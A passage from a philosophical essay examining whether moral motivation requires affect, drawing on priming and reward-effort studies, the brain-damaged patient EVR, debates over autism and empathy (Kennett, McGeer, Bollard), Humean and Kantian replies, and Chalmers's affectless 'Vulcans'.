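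The effect depended on thirst. Across all 39 participants, the faces made no reliable difference to how much people drank. A second round, with the happy and angry faces swapped, also produced no effect. The researchers suggest that people had become used to the faces by then. That is plausible, but the study is small and found an effect in only part of its data.

In a second study, 29 undergraduates took one sip of the drink and rated it. They also rated their mood on 20 adjectives, such as "irritable" and "inspired". Those who rated the drink straight after the faces said they would pay 37 cents a can if the faces were happy and 19 cents if they were angry. Thirsty participants also wanted about another half a cup after happy faces, but only another sip or two after angry ones. Again, mood did not change.

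The price result is weaker evidence of an unfelt reaction than it looks, because participants who rated their mood before tasting the drink offered almost the same price after either kind of face. The effect appeared only in those who rated their mood after tasting and rating the drink, when a brief feeling could have passed. The first study is better in this respect, since participants who rated their mood immediately after seeing the faces reported no change.

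### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, one of the researchers, is known for distinguishing wanting a reward from liking it. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives, and wanting is the motivation to get it. They usually occur together, but a smoker may badly want a cigarette that he hardly enjoys. Berridge thinks both can occur without the person being aware of them.

The second drinking study seems to separate wanting from liking. Thirsty participants who were shown happy faces wanted more of the drink and would pay more for it, but they did not rate it as more delicious or sweeter. Winkielman and colleagues' explanation is that thirst gives a drink value as an incentive, which the faces temporarily raise or lower. A drink has little of this value for someone who isn't thirsty, so the faces have little to change.

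It is less clear whether the faces also produced an unfelt liking. Berridge and Winkielman argued in *What is an unconscious emotion* (2003) that unconscious "liking" can influence how much people drink. The deliciousness ratings are not evidence either way, because they could not detect a pleasure that participants didn't feel. If the faces changed only wanting, they may have strengthened a desire in the functional sense without adding anything pleasant or unpleasant. A sentimentalist who claims that the finder's motive has valence must show either that it involves liking or disliking, or that wanting itself has valence.

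A sceptic could also say that no affect was involved. Perhaps a smile brought the idea of something good to mind, and the participants applied it to the drink. Winkielman and colleagues reply that this idea should also have made the drink seem more delicious, and that hunger should have mattered as much as thirst, but neither happened. Their reply is reasonable, although it rests on a few null results in small groups.

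### Whether the drinking result holds up

No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication. The closest is a follow-up, Winkielman and Gogolushko's (2018) *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, which found a smaller effect. Its first experiment showed 50 undergraduates faces and words that were either hidden (shown for 10 milliseconds) or clearly visible (shown for 200). They drank a little more after happy faces than after angry ones, about 34 grams against 27 when the faces were hidden and 41 against 32 when they were visible. Thirst strengthened the effect on drinking but not on pouring. Words tended to have the opposite effect to faces. In the second experiment, 48 undergraduates saw pictures or words for things such as dogs and guns. Those who saw pictures drank more after pleasant ones,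 but thirst made no difference.

Neither experiment found a change in mood. Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion that mood did not change "very tentative", because showing no change would take much larger samples. They also allow that behaviour may be more sensitive to the faces than questionnaire answers are, since a person could feel slightly more cheerful and still give the same rating.

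Related experiments also give reasons for caution. The drinking studies borrowed their method from 1990s research by Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc, who reported that hidden smiles and frowns changed how much people liked unfamiliar Chinese characters. Replication Index's *Unconscious Emotions* (2021) notes that only 16 people saw the hidden faces in the first of those experiments, and that the results were suspiciously neat. The average ratings in two control conditions fell almost exactly halfway between the ratings after smiles and after frowns, so all four comparisons were just significant. The psychologist Lynn Huestegge also reports a failure to replicate the related claim that hidden brand names influence consumers who are already hungry or thirsty.

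More recent studies disagree about whether people respond to the emotional meaning of a face they have not consciously seen. *Emotional priming depends on the degree of conscious experience* found strong evidence of no effect when people reported no experience of the hidden face. But Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness*, think that asking about awareness can disrupt the effect. They showed participants an angry or sad face for 40 milliseconds, then asked them to classify a second face as angry or sad. A group of 86 answered faster when the two faces matched. A second group of 122, who also rated how clearly they had seen the hidden face after every trial, showed no such effect. The evidence is uneven outside emotion too. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (2026) tested six people many times with hidden arrows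 and found support for unconscious influence in three of them.

These studies are about whether people can respond to something they haven't seen. The finder saw the wallet, so the question for her is whether people can have a reaction they don't feel. The visible faces in the 2018 follow-up are more relevant to that question than the hidden ones, and they too seem to have changed how much people drank without changing their reported mood. So the case for unfelt affect can be made without hidden faces, provided the mood scales would have picked up a feeling.

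The drinking studies test for felt episodes directly, by asking people how they feel. They provide only indirect evidence about valence, and none about emotion in the full sense, because the researchers did not measure participants' bodily responses. Nobody disputes that the thirsty participants had a desire to drink in the functional sense. The studies also don't involve acting on a reason as the finder did, since a stranger's smile is no reason to drink Kool-Aid and the participants didn't take it for one. At most, the studies show that an unnoticed reaction can strengthen or weaken an existing motive. This makes it harder to rule out such a reaction in the finder, but provides no evidence that she had one. Such a reaction would not vindicate Hume's own account either, if Qu is right that Hume's calm passions are faintly felt.

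### People who respond to a reward but do not work for it

Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, measured effort by how hard people squeezed a handgrip. People squeezed harder for larger sums of money even when they could not report how much was at stake, though they may still have felt something as they squeezed. Brain scans linked the effect to a region deep in the front of the brain.

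Damage to the nearby basal ganglia can cause a loss of drive called auto-activation deficit. People with it do very little on their own initiative but can act when someone prompts them. A man with this condition who noticed a wallet on a train seat might agree that somebody ought to return it, but stay where he was until his wife told him to get up.

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared 13 people with this deficit, all with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze. In another, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, to gauge how strongly the money affected them.

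Unlike the Parkinson's patients, the people with auto-activation deficit did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. They were not simply weak or confused, because they did as well as the Parkinson's patients when told how hard to squeeze. Their skin also responded to the money as much. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage had disconnected the evaluation of a reward from the effort to get it.

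If this is right, evaluating a goal and having a bodily response to it are not enough to move a person towards it. This fits well with Carruthers's view that an affective state's valence and its tendency to produce action arise separately, since one could then survive without the other. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* uses disorders of this kind to propose, more broadly, that motivation is a separate function that links emotion to action.

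The finding counts against the view that having an emotion about a goal is the same as being motivated to pursue it. But it does not refute the affect thesis, which treats affect as necessary, not sufficient. To refute the thesis, we would need people who still made an effort for the right reasons after losing their affective responses.

Squeezing on instruction does not clearly show that people can act on a reason without any feeling. The patients presumably squeezed because the experimenter had asked them to, which is a reason of sorts, and no money was at stake. But nobody showed that they had no affective response to the experimenter or to the prospect of getting the task wrong. An instruction may also trigger a movement without the person weighing anything, much as people lift a foot when a shoe-shop assistant asks them to.

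Skin conductance measures only one part of an emotion, the bodily response. It indicates how aroused someone is, but not whether the arousal is pleasant. It also does not show what the patients felt, since a person can sweat without noticing. Grip force measures desire in the functional sense, and by that measure the patients did not want a large sum more than a small one. The patients' bodily responses matched those of people with Parkinson's disease, but Parkinson's is itself often associated with apathy, so the match does not prove that the responses were normal.

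Other studies of similar damage leave open the possibility that patients value rewards less. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, describe a person who became profoundly apathetic after damage to part of the basal ganglia. In two tests of decisions made with eye movements, rewards had unusually little influence on this person, and treatment that acts on the brain chemical dopamine reversed the problem. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, asked people with related damage whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. The size of the reward influenced their choices less than usual, but effort deterred them as much as it would anyone else. Choices alone can't show whether these people valued the rewards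 less or valued them normally but were less able to act on that. Schmidt and colleagues' measurements of skin conductance support the second explanation, but only in their patients.

Depression provides a partial contrast. *Why Don't You Try Harder* reports that people with major depression squeezed harder when something aroused their emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant, but not when they could win more money. Yet they felt they had tried harder for the larger sums. So emotional arousal and the prospect of reward seem to be separate sources of effort. The pull of a reward may still involve affect, contrary to what a rationalist might hope, because a reward could have valence for someone without arousing them much.

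### EVR and judging without being moved

People with auto-activation deficit do too little, but a man known in the medical literature as EVR did a great deal, most of it with disastrous results. He was a successful professional with a wife and two children before surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with tissue from the lower part of both frontal lobes, when he was 35. Afterwards his memory was still good and his intelligence well above average, but he divorced twice, could not keep a job, and went into reckless business ventures, one of which went bankrupt.

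The surgery had damaged EVR's ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. People with such damage often report less emotional experience than before and show little rise in skin conductance when they see disturbing pictures. Yet EVR did well on tests of moral reasoning. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, the philosopher Adina Roskies (2003) argues that people like EVR make normal moral judgments but are not inclined to act on them. She calls them "walking counterexamples" to motivational internalism, the view that moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it.

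If Roskies is right, the case also seems to support the affect thesis. EVR would have kept his moral beliefs, lost much of his emotion, and stopped caring about doing what he believed was right. That would be a problem for Jeanette Kennett's view that reverence for reason moves people who judge that they have a reason. Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine dispute both of Roskies's claims, that these patients make moral judgments of the relevant kind and that they are unmoved by them.

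### Whether EVR made the right kind of judgment

According to Miller, Kennett and Fine object that Roskies relies mainly on a single patient, EVR, and that the tests asked him only what other people should do. They say that researchers have rarely studied moral reasoning in people with this damage. In their version of internalism, a person who judges that she ought to do something here and now will be motivated to do it, other things being equal. A man can correctly say that a character in a story should return a wallet without ever having judged that he should return one he is holding.

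Roskies replies that further studies show these patients making genuine moral judgments. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) answers a related objection from the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who suggests that the patients only reason hypothetically. They might accept that if slavery is wrong then selling people is wrong, without believing that slavery is wrong. Roskies points out that accepting the conditional alone would not enable them to answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", yet they answer such questions as other people do.

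This is a good reply to Cholbi, but it does not fully answer Kennett and Fine. It shows that patients have general moral beliefs, whereas Kennett and Fine want to know what patients judge about their own situation while they are in it. EVR may believe that people should keep their promises but fail to notice that he is about to break one. To test this, a researcher would have to ask patients what they ought to do when they have to act.

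### Whether EVR was unmoved

Kennett and Fine also doubt that EVR lacked moral motivation. They think a general problem with making decisions better explains his behaviour, since he looked after his own interests as badly as anyone else's. We wouldn't conclude that someone didn't want to be rich because they went bankrupt. Similarly, perhaps EVR wanted to do right but could not form a sensible plan for doing it. Miller quotes their conclusion that the clinical literature has not produced "a single clear-cut example of the amoralist".

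Roskies answers that a counterexample to internalism does not have to involve morality alone. If EVR had lost the motivation to act on any of his judgments, he would have lost it for the moral ones too. That is right, but his failures in business don't show whether he had lost his motivation or just his ability to act on it well. Only a loss of motivation would count against internalism.

The evidence from skin conductance does not settle this either. Yang argues in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient* that treating skin conductance as a measure of motivation is probably a mistake. Schmidt and colleagues' experiment supports this, because their patients' skin responded to money that did not make them try harder. If a bodily response can occur without motivation, we need a separate reason to think that motivation requires a bodily response.

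Roskies also thinks that Kennett and Fine's version of internalism is too weak to be interesting, because its defenders can dismiss any apparent counterexample by saying that other things were not equal. Brain damage is an obvious reason to say so. Michael Smith defends a version on which a person who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. EVR could be practically irrational, so his case would not refute this version. Korsgaard would say much the same, since she thinks illness can stop people from responding to reasons they recognise. These versions are harder to refute, but they leave open whether EVR needed emotion in order to be motivated.

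### What the damage removed

Even if Roskies is right on both points, it does not follow that EVR was unmoved because he lacked emotion. On Roskies's own model, the damaged area is part of a pathway through which moral thoughts normally activate both the emotional and the motivational systems. Damage to it should therefore disrupt both emotion and motivation, even if neither depends on the other.

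The model has another consequence that a rationalist may find less welcome. Roskies thinks people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and cites evidence that damage early in life prevents people from learning them. The hippocampus is similar in that people need it to form new memories but can still remember much of their earlier life after it is damaged. If the area contributes emotion to moral learning, someone might need feelings to become a moral judge but not to remain one, like the man who gave up alcohol out of shame and kept his resolution after the shame had faded. But the damage affects more than emotion, so we can't tell from early cases which loss prevented the learning.

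The studies of EVR and similar patients assess felt episodes through the patients' reports of their feelings, and the bodily side of emotion through skin conductance. Both are reduced but not absent. The studies do not measure valence separately, and Roskies disagrees with Kennett and Fine about whether the patients keep a functional desire to do what they think right. A better test would combine these measures with an opportunity to act. Researchers could leave a patient alone with someone else's wallet, ask what he thinks he ought to do, and see whether he returns it. If he did so reliably, with no sign of pleasure, displeasure or bodily response, that would be strong evidence against the affect thesis.

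## Whether the autism counterexample survives

EVR seemed to know what was right without caring about it, though Kennett disputes that description of him. The autism counterexample comes from her best-known argument about feeling and morality, which concerns psychopaths and autistic people.

### Kennett's argument

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, criticises the argument and sets it out roughly like this:

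1. Psychopaths are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. But autistic people are not amoral.
4. So a lack of empathy does not explain why psychopaths are amoral, and moral agency does not require empathy.
5. Autistic people have a reverence for reason, and psychopaths do not.
6. So reverence for reason, and not empathy, is the core moral motive.

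Steps 2 and 3 would be enough to refute the empathy thesis, since even one moral agent without empathy would show that moral agency does not require it. Kennett needs the case of psychopaths only for her positive claim about reverence for reason, and that part of the argument has a gap. Even if autistic people can be moral without empathy, the lack of it may still help to explain why psychopaths are amoral, because psychopaths may also lack whatever autistic people rely on instead.

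For step 5, Kennett relies partly on autistic people's accounts of themselves. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, described her memories of how people behave as a library of videotapes, which she replays to predict what someone will do. Kennett calls this method "cold" because it makes no essential use of emotion. Bollard objects that it shows how Grandin finds out what other people think and feel, but not why she wants to know. She may just be trying to make the world more intelligible, and a good salesman could keep a similar library.

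Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, once met someone who was sobbing with grief and could not answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something was better than doing nothing, but had to work out that the person needed a comforting touch. Kennett thinks the motive was a concern to do the right thing, "whatever that might turn out to be". Bollard suggests two other motives that fit the story equally well. Sinclair may have wanted to do whatever people normally do when someone cries, or may simply have wanted to comfort the person.

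These motives would have led to different acts in other circumstances. If the person had begged for a comforting lie, a wish to comfort would have favoured telling it, while a wish to do right might not have. Nothing like that happened, so Bollard is right that the story does not show which motive Sinclair had. Bollard's further claim that the tears affected Sinclair emotionally is less convincing, because the passage Kennett quotes mentions only what Sinclair noticed and worked out.

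Dineen (2018), in *Kant, emotion and autism*, defends a Kantian approach like Kennett's and admits that it is hard to say for sure whether autistic people act from duty. But Dineen points out that Kant thought nobody can be sure of this about anyone. That is a fair answer to a critic who demands proof, but step 5 still needs some positive evidence, and doubt about everyone's motives does not provide it.

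### A passion for order

McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, agrees with Kennett that autistic people are moral agents but thinks that affect moves them. According to Miller, McGeer says that they follow moral rules as such, without much understanding of what the rules are for (p. 240). They have a strong need to impose order on surroundings they find hard to manage, so they look for simple principles behind whatever rules they find in place (p. 242). For example, a boy at a new school might learn that pupils queue for lunch in order of arrival, and be upset when a teacher lets a friend's child in at the front. He can reason that someone has broken the rule, but if McGeer is right, he minds because he has a passion for order.

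From this, McGeer concludes that people respect reason because they recognise that it helps them pursue ends they already care about. On this account, affect makes them care (p. 246). Three kinds of concern can do this: compassion for others, concern with social position and social structure, and concern with what McGeer calls "cosmic" structure and position (p. 229). Someone with strong cosmic concern and weak compassion can still be a moral agent, though of a different sort from most people. Psychopaths seem to lack at least one of the three concerns (p. 254). McGeer therefore gives up the empathy thesis but keeps the affect thesis.

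Kennett (2008), in *Reasons, Reverence, and Value*, makes two replies. The first is that reverence for reason is a disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons, not a single felt motive, like awe, that could compete with compassion or a love of order. Kennett compares it with empathy, which is also a disposition and not a feeling (pp. 260–262). The second reply reverses McGeer's explanation by suggesting that the wish for order may itself come from a rational tendency to make sense of one's own actions and to prefer actions one can make sense of (p. 261). This tendency is close to the aim Velleman attributes to every agent. On this view, the boy is upset because he can no longer make sense of what everyone in the queue is doing.

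The first reply is correct but does not help the counterexample much. Empathy is a disposition to have feelings, so a disposition can be thoroughly affective without being a feeling. Reverence for reason might be a disposition to feel uneasy whenever one cannot justify what one is doing. To show that this reverence is free of affect, Kennett would have to say what it disposes people to do and show that it does not dispose them to feel anything.

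The second reply shows that McGeer has not proved that the love of order comes first. But a wish to understand what one is doing explains a liking for order better than it explains morality, since a pickpocket usually understands what he is doing. It is also hard to tell the two accounts apart by watching someone follow rules, so we would need a case in which order and reasons conflict. Suppose a woman having an asthma attack asks a man who cares a great deal about queues to let her go ahead of him at the chemist's. If he lets her through and thinks no more about it, that fits Kennett's account. If he does so but is upset all afternoon, he has a passion for order that something else outweighed.

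Miller also reports two objections to McGeer from the philosopher Heidi Maibom. Maibom cannot see how a concern with cosmic order connects with moral action, or with wanting little things done the right way (p. 267). A person may wonder why the universe has laws and still not care who gets lunch first. She also thinks that McGeer's second concern, with social position and structure, explains the love of order better (p. 268). The boy may cling to the rules of the queue because he relies on them to know how to get along with the other children.

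The first objection is good, because McGeer uses "order" for both physics and queues and needs a link between them. The second is more doubtful. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that autistic people rely less than others on the people around them to validate their moral judgments, and that this can protect them when those people apply moral rules badly. The paper also says that autistic people generally care about being able to justify their actions to others. They may therefore care about social structure and justification without caring much about their own standing. In any case, Maibom's proposal replaces one affective concern with another, so it wouldn't rescue the counterexample.

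### Whether autistic people lack empathy

Bollard mainly disputes step 2. Kennett defines empathy as imagining oneself in another person's place, with "resulting emotional contagion". If that were the only way to share a feeling, anyone who struggled to imagine another person's place would also struggle to share their feelings. Bollard separates cognitive empathy from affective empathy, which is having a fitting emotional response to what someone feels. Bollard argues that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but that their affective empathy is largely intact.

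Bollard uses a study by Isabel Dziobek and colleagues (2008), who showed photographs of people to autistic and non-autistic adults and asked what the people in them were feeling. The autistic group did significantly worse. But when the researchers told participants the right answers, the autistic group reacted as emotionally as the others. In another study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who noticed responded emotionally and comforted the parent as often as other children.

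Psychopaths show roughly the opposite pattern to autistic people. In one experiment, 25 psychopaths understood the thoughts and feelings of characters in stories as well as 25 other people did. But psychopaths have unusually weak bodily responses to other people's distress. So autistic people and psychopaths seem to lack different things, and weak affective empathy may still explain why psychopaths are amoral.

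Later studies suggest that "intact" is too strong. *Affective and cognitive empathy in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* used Dziobek's test and found that autistic adolescents shared negative emotions less than others did, though they shared positive ones about as much. This matters for Bollard's argument because the feelings most relevant to morality are responses to distress. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* gave 34 autistic people and 33 others short written descriptions of emotional situations. The autistic group scored lower on both kinds of empathy, whether they imagined the situation happening to a friend or a stranger. They also expected to react less when they imagined it happening to themselves, and this statistically explained part of the difference in empathy. If their emotions are generally weaker, they are a more interesting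 test of the affect thesis than Bollard allows, although their reactions were not absent.

Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy and Autism*, gave 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic adults a questionnaire with items such as whether seeing or hearing someone who is sad makes them sad too. On average, the autistic group scored lower on recognising other people's emotions and on sharing them, whether positive or negative, although Brett and colleagues had predicted that they would score higher on sharing negative ones. The result broadly agrees with a meta-analysis by Song, Nie and colleagues (2019), *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, which covered 51 studies of 2,095 autistic people and 2,869 others. According to Brett and colleagues, it found that autistic people report more difficulty with both kinds of empathy.

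These questionnaires may exaggerate the shortage of affective empathy. A woman who doesn't notice that her brother is sad won't become sad with him, and she may truthfully report that his moods rarely affect her. Dziobek and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants what the people in the photographs were feeling. Their result could be consistent with the questionnaires if autistic people share fewer feelings in everyday life because they notice fewer of them.

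Empathy also varied more in Brett and colleagues' autistic group than in the comparison group, and they warn that the average differences may not hold for every autistic person. So neither "autistic people lack empathy" nor "autistic people have intact affective empathy" is true as a generalisation.

### Feelings that people cannot identify

Some of the difference may come from alexithymia. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings, and they tend to attend to outward events instead of emotions. It is separate from autism but often accompanies it. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that alexithymia affects about 50 per cent of autistic people but rarely more than 5 per cent of people in community samples. According to the alexithymia hypothesis, it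 accounts for most of the empathy problems that researchers have attributed to autism.

The evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found autistic people as empathetic as others after controlling for alexithymia, and one that found autistic traits predicted empathy more strongly than alexithymia did. *The Moderating Effect of Sex on Autistic Trait Emotional Intelligence* found lower empathy in autistic adults, but empathy no longer predicted autistic traits when the researchers controlled for alexithymia and emotional intelligence. This only partly supports the hypothesis, since emotional intelligence may have accounted for some of the change.

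Wang and colleagues' own study measured autistic traits in 713 Chinese university students, none of whom reported a history of mental illness. Students with more of these traits felt slightly less concern for people in trouble (a correlation of −0.13) but were more distressed by other people's suffering (0.28). Difficulty identifying feelings accounted for about a third of the link with distress, and the habit of attending to outward events accounted for about a fifth of the link with concern. The data come from a single questionnaire survey, so they cannot show causation, and students with autistic traits may differ from people with a diagnosis. Still, the students with more autistic traits did not lack affect, although their distress was mainly about themselves and might make a person leave instead of helping.

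Alexithymia also affects how much we can learn from people's reports. Hume said that people mistake calm passions for reasoning. If a man with alexithymia returns a wallet and says he felt nothing and just saw that returning it was right, he could be making that mistake. His report is therefore weaker evidence against the affect thesis than the train passenger's. But his tendency to overlook feelings doesn't show that he had one when he returned the wallet.

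This is a problem for the counterexample, because its defender needs people who have little empathy but can reliably report their feelings. If the alexithymia hypothesis is right, such people will be hard to find among autistic people, since most of those with little empathy will also have trouble identifying their feelings. If the hypothesis is wrong, there should be more of them.

### Whether feeling does the moral work

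Dineen accepts that autistic people have affective empathy but argues that it does not do "the moral work". Autistic adolescents in one study described themselves as compassionate but had difficulty using their compassion to decide what to do in challenging situations. They were also more distressed than other adolescents. Dineen illustrates this with Anne, an autistic girl who is afraid of music and dancing and breaks the CD for a class party. She may be sorry that her classmates are disappointed, but she cannot understand why they are or how to cheer them up.

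The example shows that Anne's compassion gives her no guidance about what to do, but not that it fails to move her. A man who cannot bear his baby's crying and does not know how to stop it may ring his sister for advice. His distress does not guide him, but it is the reason he calls. Anne might similarly ask her teacher how to make amends because she is sorry. She would then use reasoning to find the right act, but she would have started looking for it because of a feeling.

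Bollard goes further and argues that affective empathy is a crucial part of autistic people's ability to act from reverence for reason. People must notice someone's distress before they can help, and Bollard thinks affective empathy is one way they notice it. Kant himself said that people should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the feelings they have there can help them do their duty.

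This fits badly with Bollard's own evidence. The autistic children in the hammer study responded emotionally only after they had noticed the parent was hurt, so the response cannot have made them notice. Feeling may have made them pay closer attention afterwards, but that is a smaller role. A lifeguard can also learn the signs of drowning from a manual. The empathy thesis also requires empathy to be more than useful, since the train passenger returned the wallet without seeing anybody in distress.

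### Whether autistic people have a sense of morality

Step 3 is safer than step 2. According to *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, there is much evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding, and others are right to hold them accountable for what they do. But Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith doubt that autistic people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most children think that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it. A child who treated both rules alike might be following rules without having any moral sense. In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, de Vignemont and Frith propose to study the autistic sense of morality by distinguishing an egocentric stance (roughly, thinking about others in relation to oneself) from an allocentric one (thinking about them independently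 of that relation).

Dineen describes a study that provides a partial answer. Jing Li and colleagues (2014) told stories to autistic and non-autistic children, who judged whether the characters were naughty or nice and then played games with them. Both groups judged correctly, and the autistic children judged harming others more severely. We would not expect this of children who were indifferent to harm, although the study didn't test whether they would condemn harm that a teacher permitted. In the games, the autistic children cooperated as much with naughty partners as with nice ones, while the non-autistic children preferred the nice ones. Dineen suggests that the autistic children may not have realized that a child who had been naughty was likely to be naughty again, or that they may have wanted to treat everyone fairly. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the two have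 very different implications for Kennett.

### Which autistic people the argument is about

Kennett discusses only people whom clinicians describe as high-functioning, roughly those with average or higher intelligence. Hens et al. (2019) avoid the term because it does not always convey how well a person can function or how severe their difficulties are. They add that researchers disagree about what causes autism and even about what constitutes it. This disagreement is a bigger problem for McGeer than for Kennett, because one autistic person who acted morally without empathy would refute the empathy thesis, whereas McGeer explains the morality of autistic people in general by a single passion, which some of them may not have.

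Other critics deny that autistic people are the ones with a deficit. Critical Neurodiversity attributes the claim that autistic people are not full moral agents to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism*, and objects that this reasoning takes everyone else's moral agency for granted. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he calls the double empathy problem. A non-autistic teacher who thinks an autistic boy is being rude, when the noise in the canteen is hurting him, has also failed at cognitive empathy.

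If these critics are right, Kennett defends autistic people's moral agency with a premise that understates their abilities. Their agency is easier to defend without this premise, because there is less to explain. But rejecting it weakens the counterexample, which requires moral agents with very little empathy. Brett and colleagues' results vary widely, so some autistic people probably fit this description. Some non-autistic people may fit it too, like the cold man in Kant's *Groundwork*.

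Kennett has made the empathy thesis doubtful but has not refuted it. In *Caring and Empathy*, Driver (2010) reasonably argues that Michael Slote, a sentimentalist whose theory emphasises caring and empathy, has not dealt sufficiently with the autism case. Slote's defenders could answer that a moral agent needs only a little empathy, which almost everyone has. Because a difference between group averages cannot rule this out, a researcher would have to find particular people who have next to no affective empathy, even after someone has told them what others feel, and show that they reliably do right by others.

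### The sentimentalist's reply, with Hume

The autism case refutes the wider affect thesis only if the concern that moves autistic people involves no affect, and nobody has shown this. Autistic people have many feelings besides empathy, and the passion for order that McGeer describes is a plausible example. This blocks the counterexample but does not show that the thesis is true. A sentimentalist may therefore want to use Hume or Kant to prove that a concern for reasons is itself an affect.

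The argument from Hume's classification is that autistic people's concern for reasons is a calm passion and, since calm passions are feelings, a feeling moves them after all. If this argument worked, it would rescue the affect thesis in the form most sentimentalists want, because Hume thinks the passion comes first and reasoning serves it. If an autistic accountant discovered that her firm had charged a client twice and reported it, Hume would say that she already cared about something, such as honesty, and that her reasoning only showed her where the money had gone.

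But Hume never listed a passion for reasons as such. His reason for saying that she felt one without noticing is that a passion sets every end, and whether that is true of people like her is what is in dispute. A present-day Humean would do better to rely on McGeer, because the boy in the lunch queue was visibly upset, so his passion for order does not have to be calm or hidden. But then the support for the affect thesis would come from observing the boy, and Hume's classification would add nothing. That observation would also support the thesis only for people who have this passion.

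Hume's version does not save the empathy thesis. Hume traced people's esteem for justice to sympathy, so if the accountant shares few of other people's feelings, his followers would have to find another source for her concern, as McGeer does.

### The reply with Kant

On Kant's classification, the accountant's recognition that the firm owes the client money produces respect for the moral law. Respect is a feeling, so her motive includes affect, and the affect thesis seems to survive. This defence depends on Kant's doubtful derivation of respect, which would apply to autistic and non-autistic people alike.

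How far this supports the affect thesis depends on how we read Kant. If the feeling of respect is a by-product, as Reath thinks, it only accompanies whatever moves the accountant. If it helps to move her, as McCarty thinks, the affect thesis is true in the sense that sentimentalists care about.

On either reading, however, she has the feeling because she has recognised a duty, and she need not have had any passion for honesty beforehand, which is the rationalist's main point. A sentimentalist who uses Kant to show that autistic people feel something when they do right also accepts that reason can produce the feeling. Kennett would have little to object to here. She presents her account as Kantian, and Dineen quotes her remark that autistic people "display moral concerns, moral feeling and a sense of duty" (2002, p. 349). Kennett rejects the view that moral agency depends on empathy, and Kant's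 version of the reply gives that view no support.

If Kant is right, it would be wrong to conclude from the autism case that human moral motivation needs no feeling of any kind.

### The reply with a functional desire

The last version uses no theory of feeling. The accountant acted because the client was owed money, so she was disposed to get it repaid. That disposition is a desire in the functional sense, so a sentimentalist might conclude that something affective moved her.

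The first part is true, as it would be of anyone who acted on a reason. The last part changes the meaning of "affect". If the word means a functional desire throughout, Kennett's argument was never an objection to the affect thesis. If it means something felt, pleasant or unpleasant, or emotional, the accountant's disposition to report the error does not show that she had any affect.

Sinhababu's theory would fill the gap by adding that desires dispose people to feel pleased or displeased. The accountant should then be relieved to hear that the client has the money, and dismayed if her manager deletes the report. This claim about valence is testable, though asking the accountant how she felt would not be enough if she had alexithymia. Without an addition like this, the functional version preserves only a thesis that sentimentalists and rationalists already share.

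## Whether a system without affect could act on reasons

The accountant who reported the double charge had feelings, like everyone else discussed in the autism debate, so a feeling may have moved her to report it. No feeling could move an agent that had no affect at all. Philosophers have imagined such agents, some conscious and some not, and the language models that now write software and answer email may be real examples.

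### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. Suppose a Vulcan finds the wallet on the train. She reads the address and judges that the owner ought to have it back. The thought of returning it does not please her, and keeping it would not make her uneasy. Chalmers thinks her judgment could still move her to return it.

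He argues that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also appeals to Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. If motivation can occur without affect, he says, it is hard to see why a being without the capacity for affect could not be motivated.

A Humean will dispute the mundane cases, like the finder's, by saying that the feeling was there but faint. As for the second argument, even if people can want something they do not like, it doesn't follow that a being that had never liked anything could want something. These people have liked other things before, and may have learned what to want from that. No known human being could settle the matter. Even Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Chalmers mentions, has plenty of pleasant feelings, though she feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness.

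For Hume, a being without passions could work out where the owner lived but would have no motive to go there. A Vulcan may still have a passion, though. She feels neither pleasure nor displeasure, but Hume could say she has a faint impression of goodwill that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Since he thinks that satisfying such a desire brings pleasure, he would then have to explain why it brought her none.

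Chalmers quotes a passage from notes on Kant's metaphysics lectures (28:246) in which Kant seems to agree with Hume. Kant says that rational beings who lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them". However, scholars date these notes to the 1770s, when Kant was still trying to explain how a moral judgment could move the will, and the passage is hard to reconcile with his later view that a holy will acts on the law without feeling. The Vulcan's will is not holy, because she may plan to be home by six and be tempted to leave the wallet where it is. But giving up her plan would not hurt her, so Kant could not derive respect from that pain, as he does for human beings.

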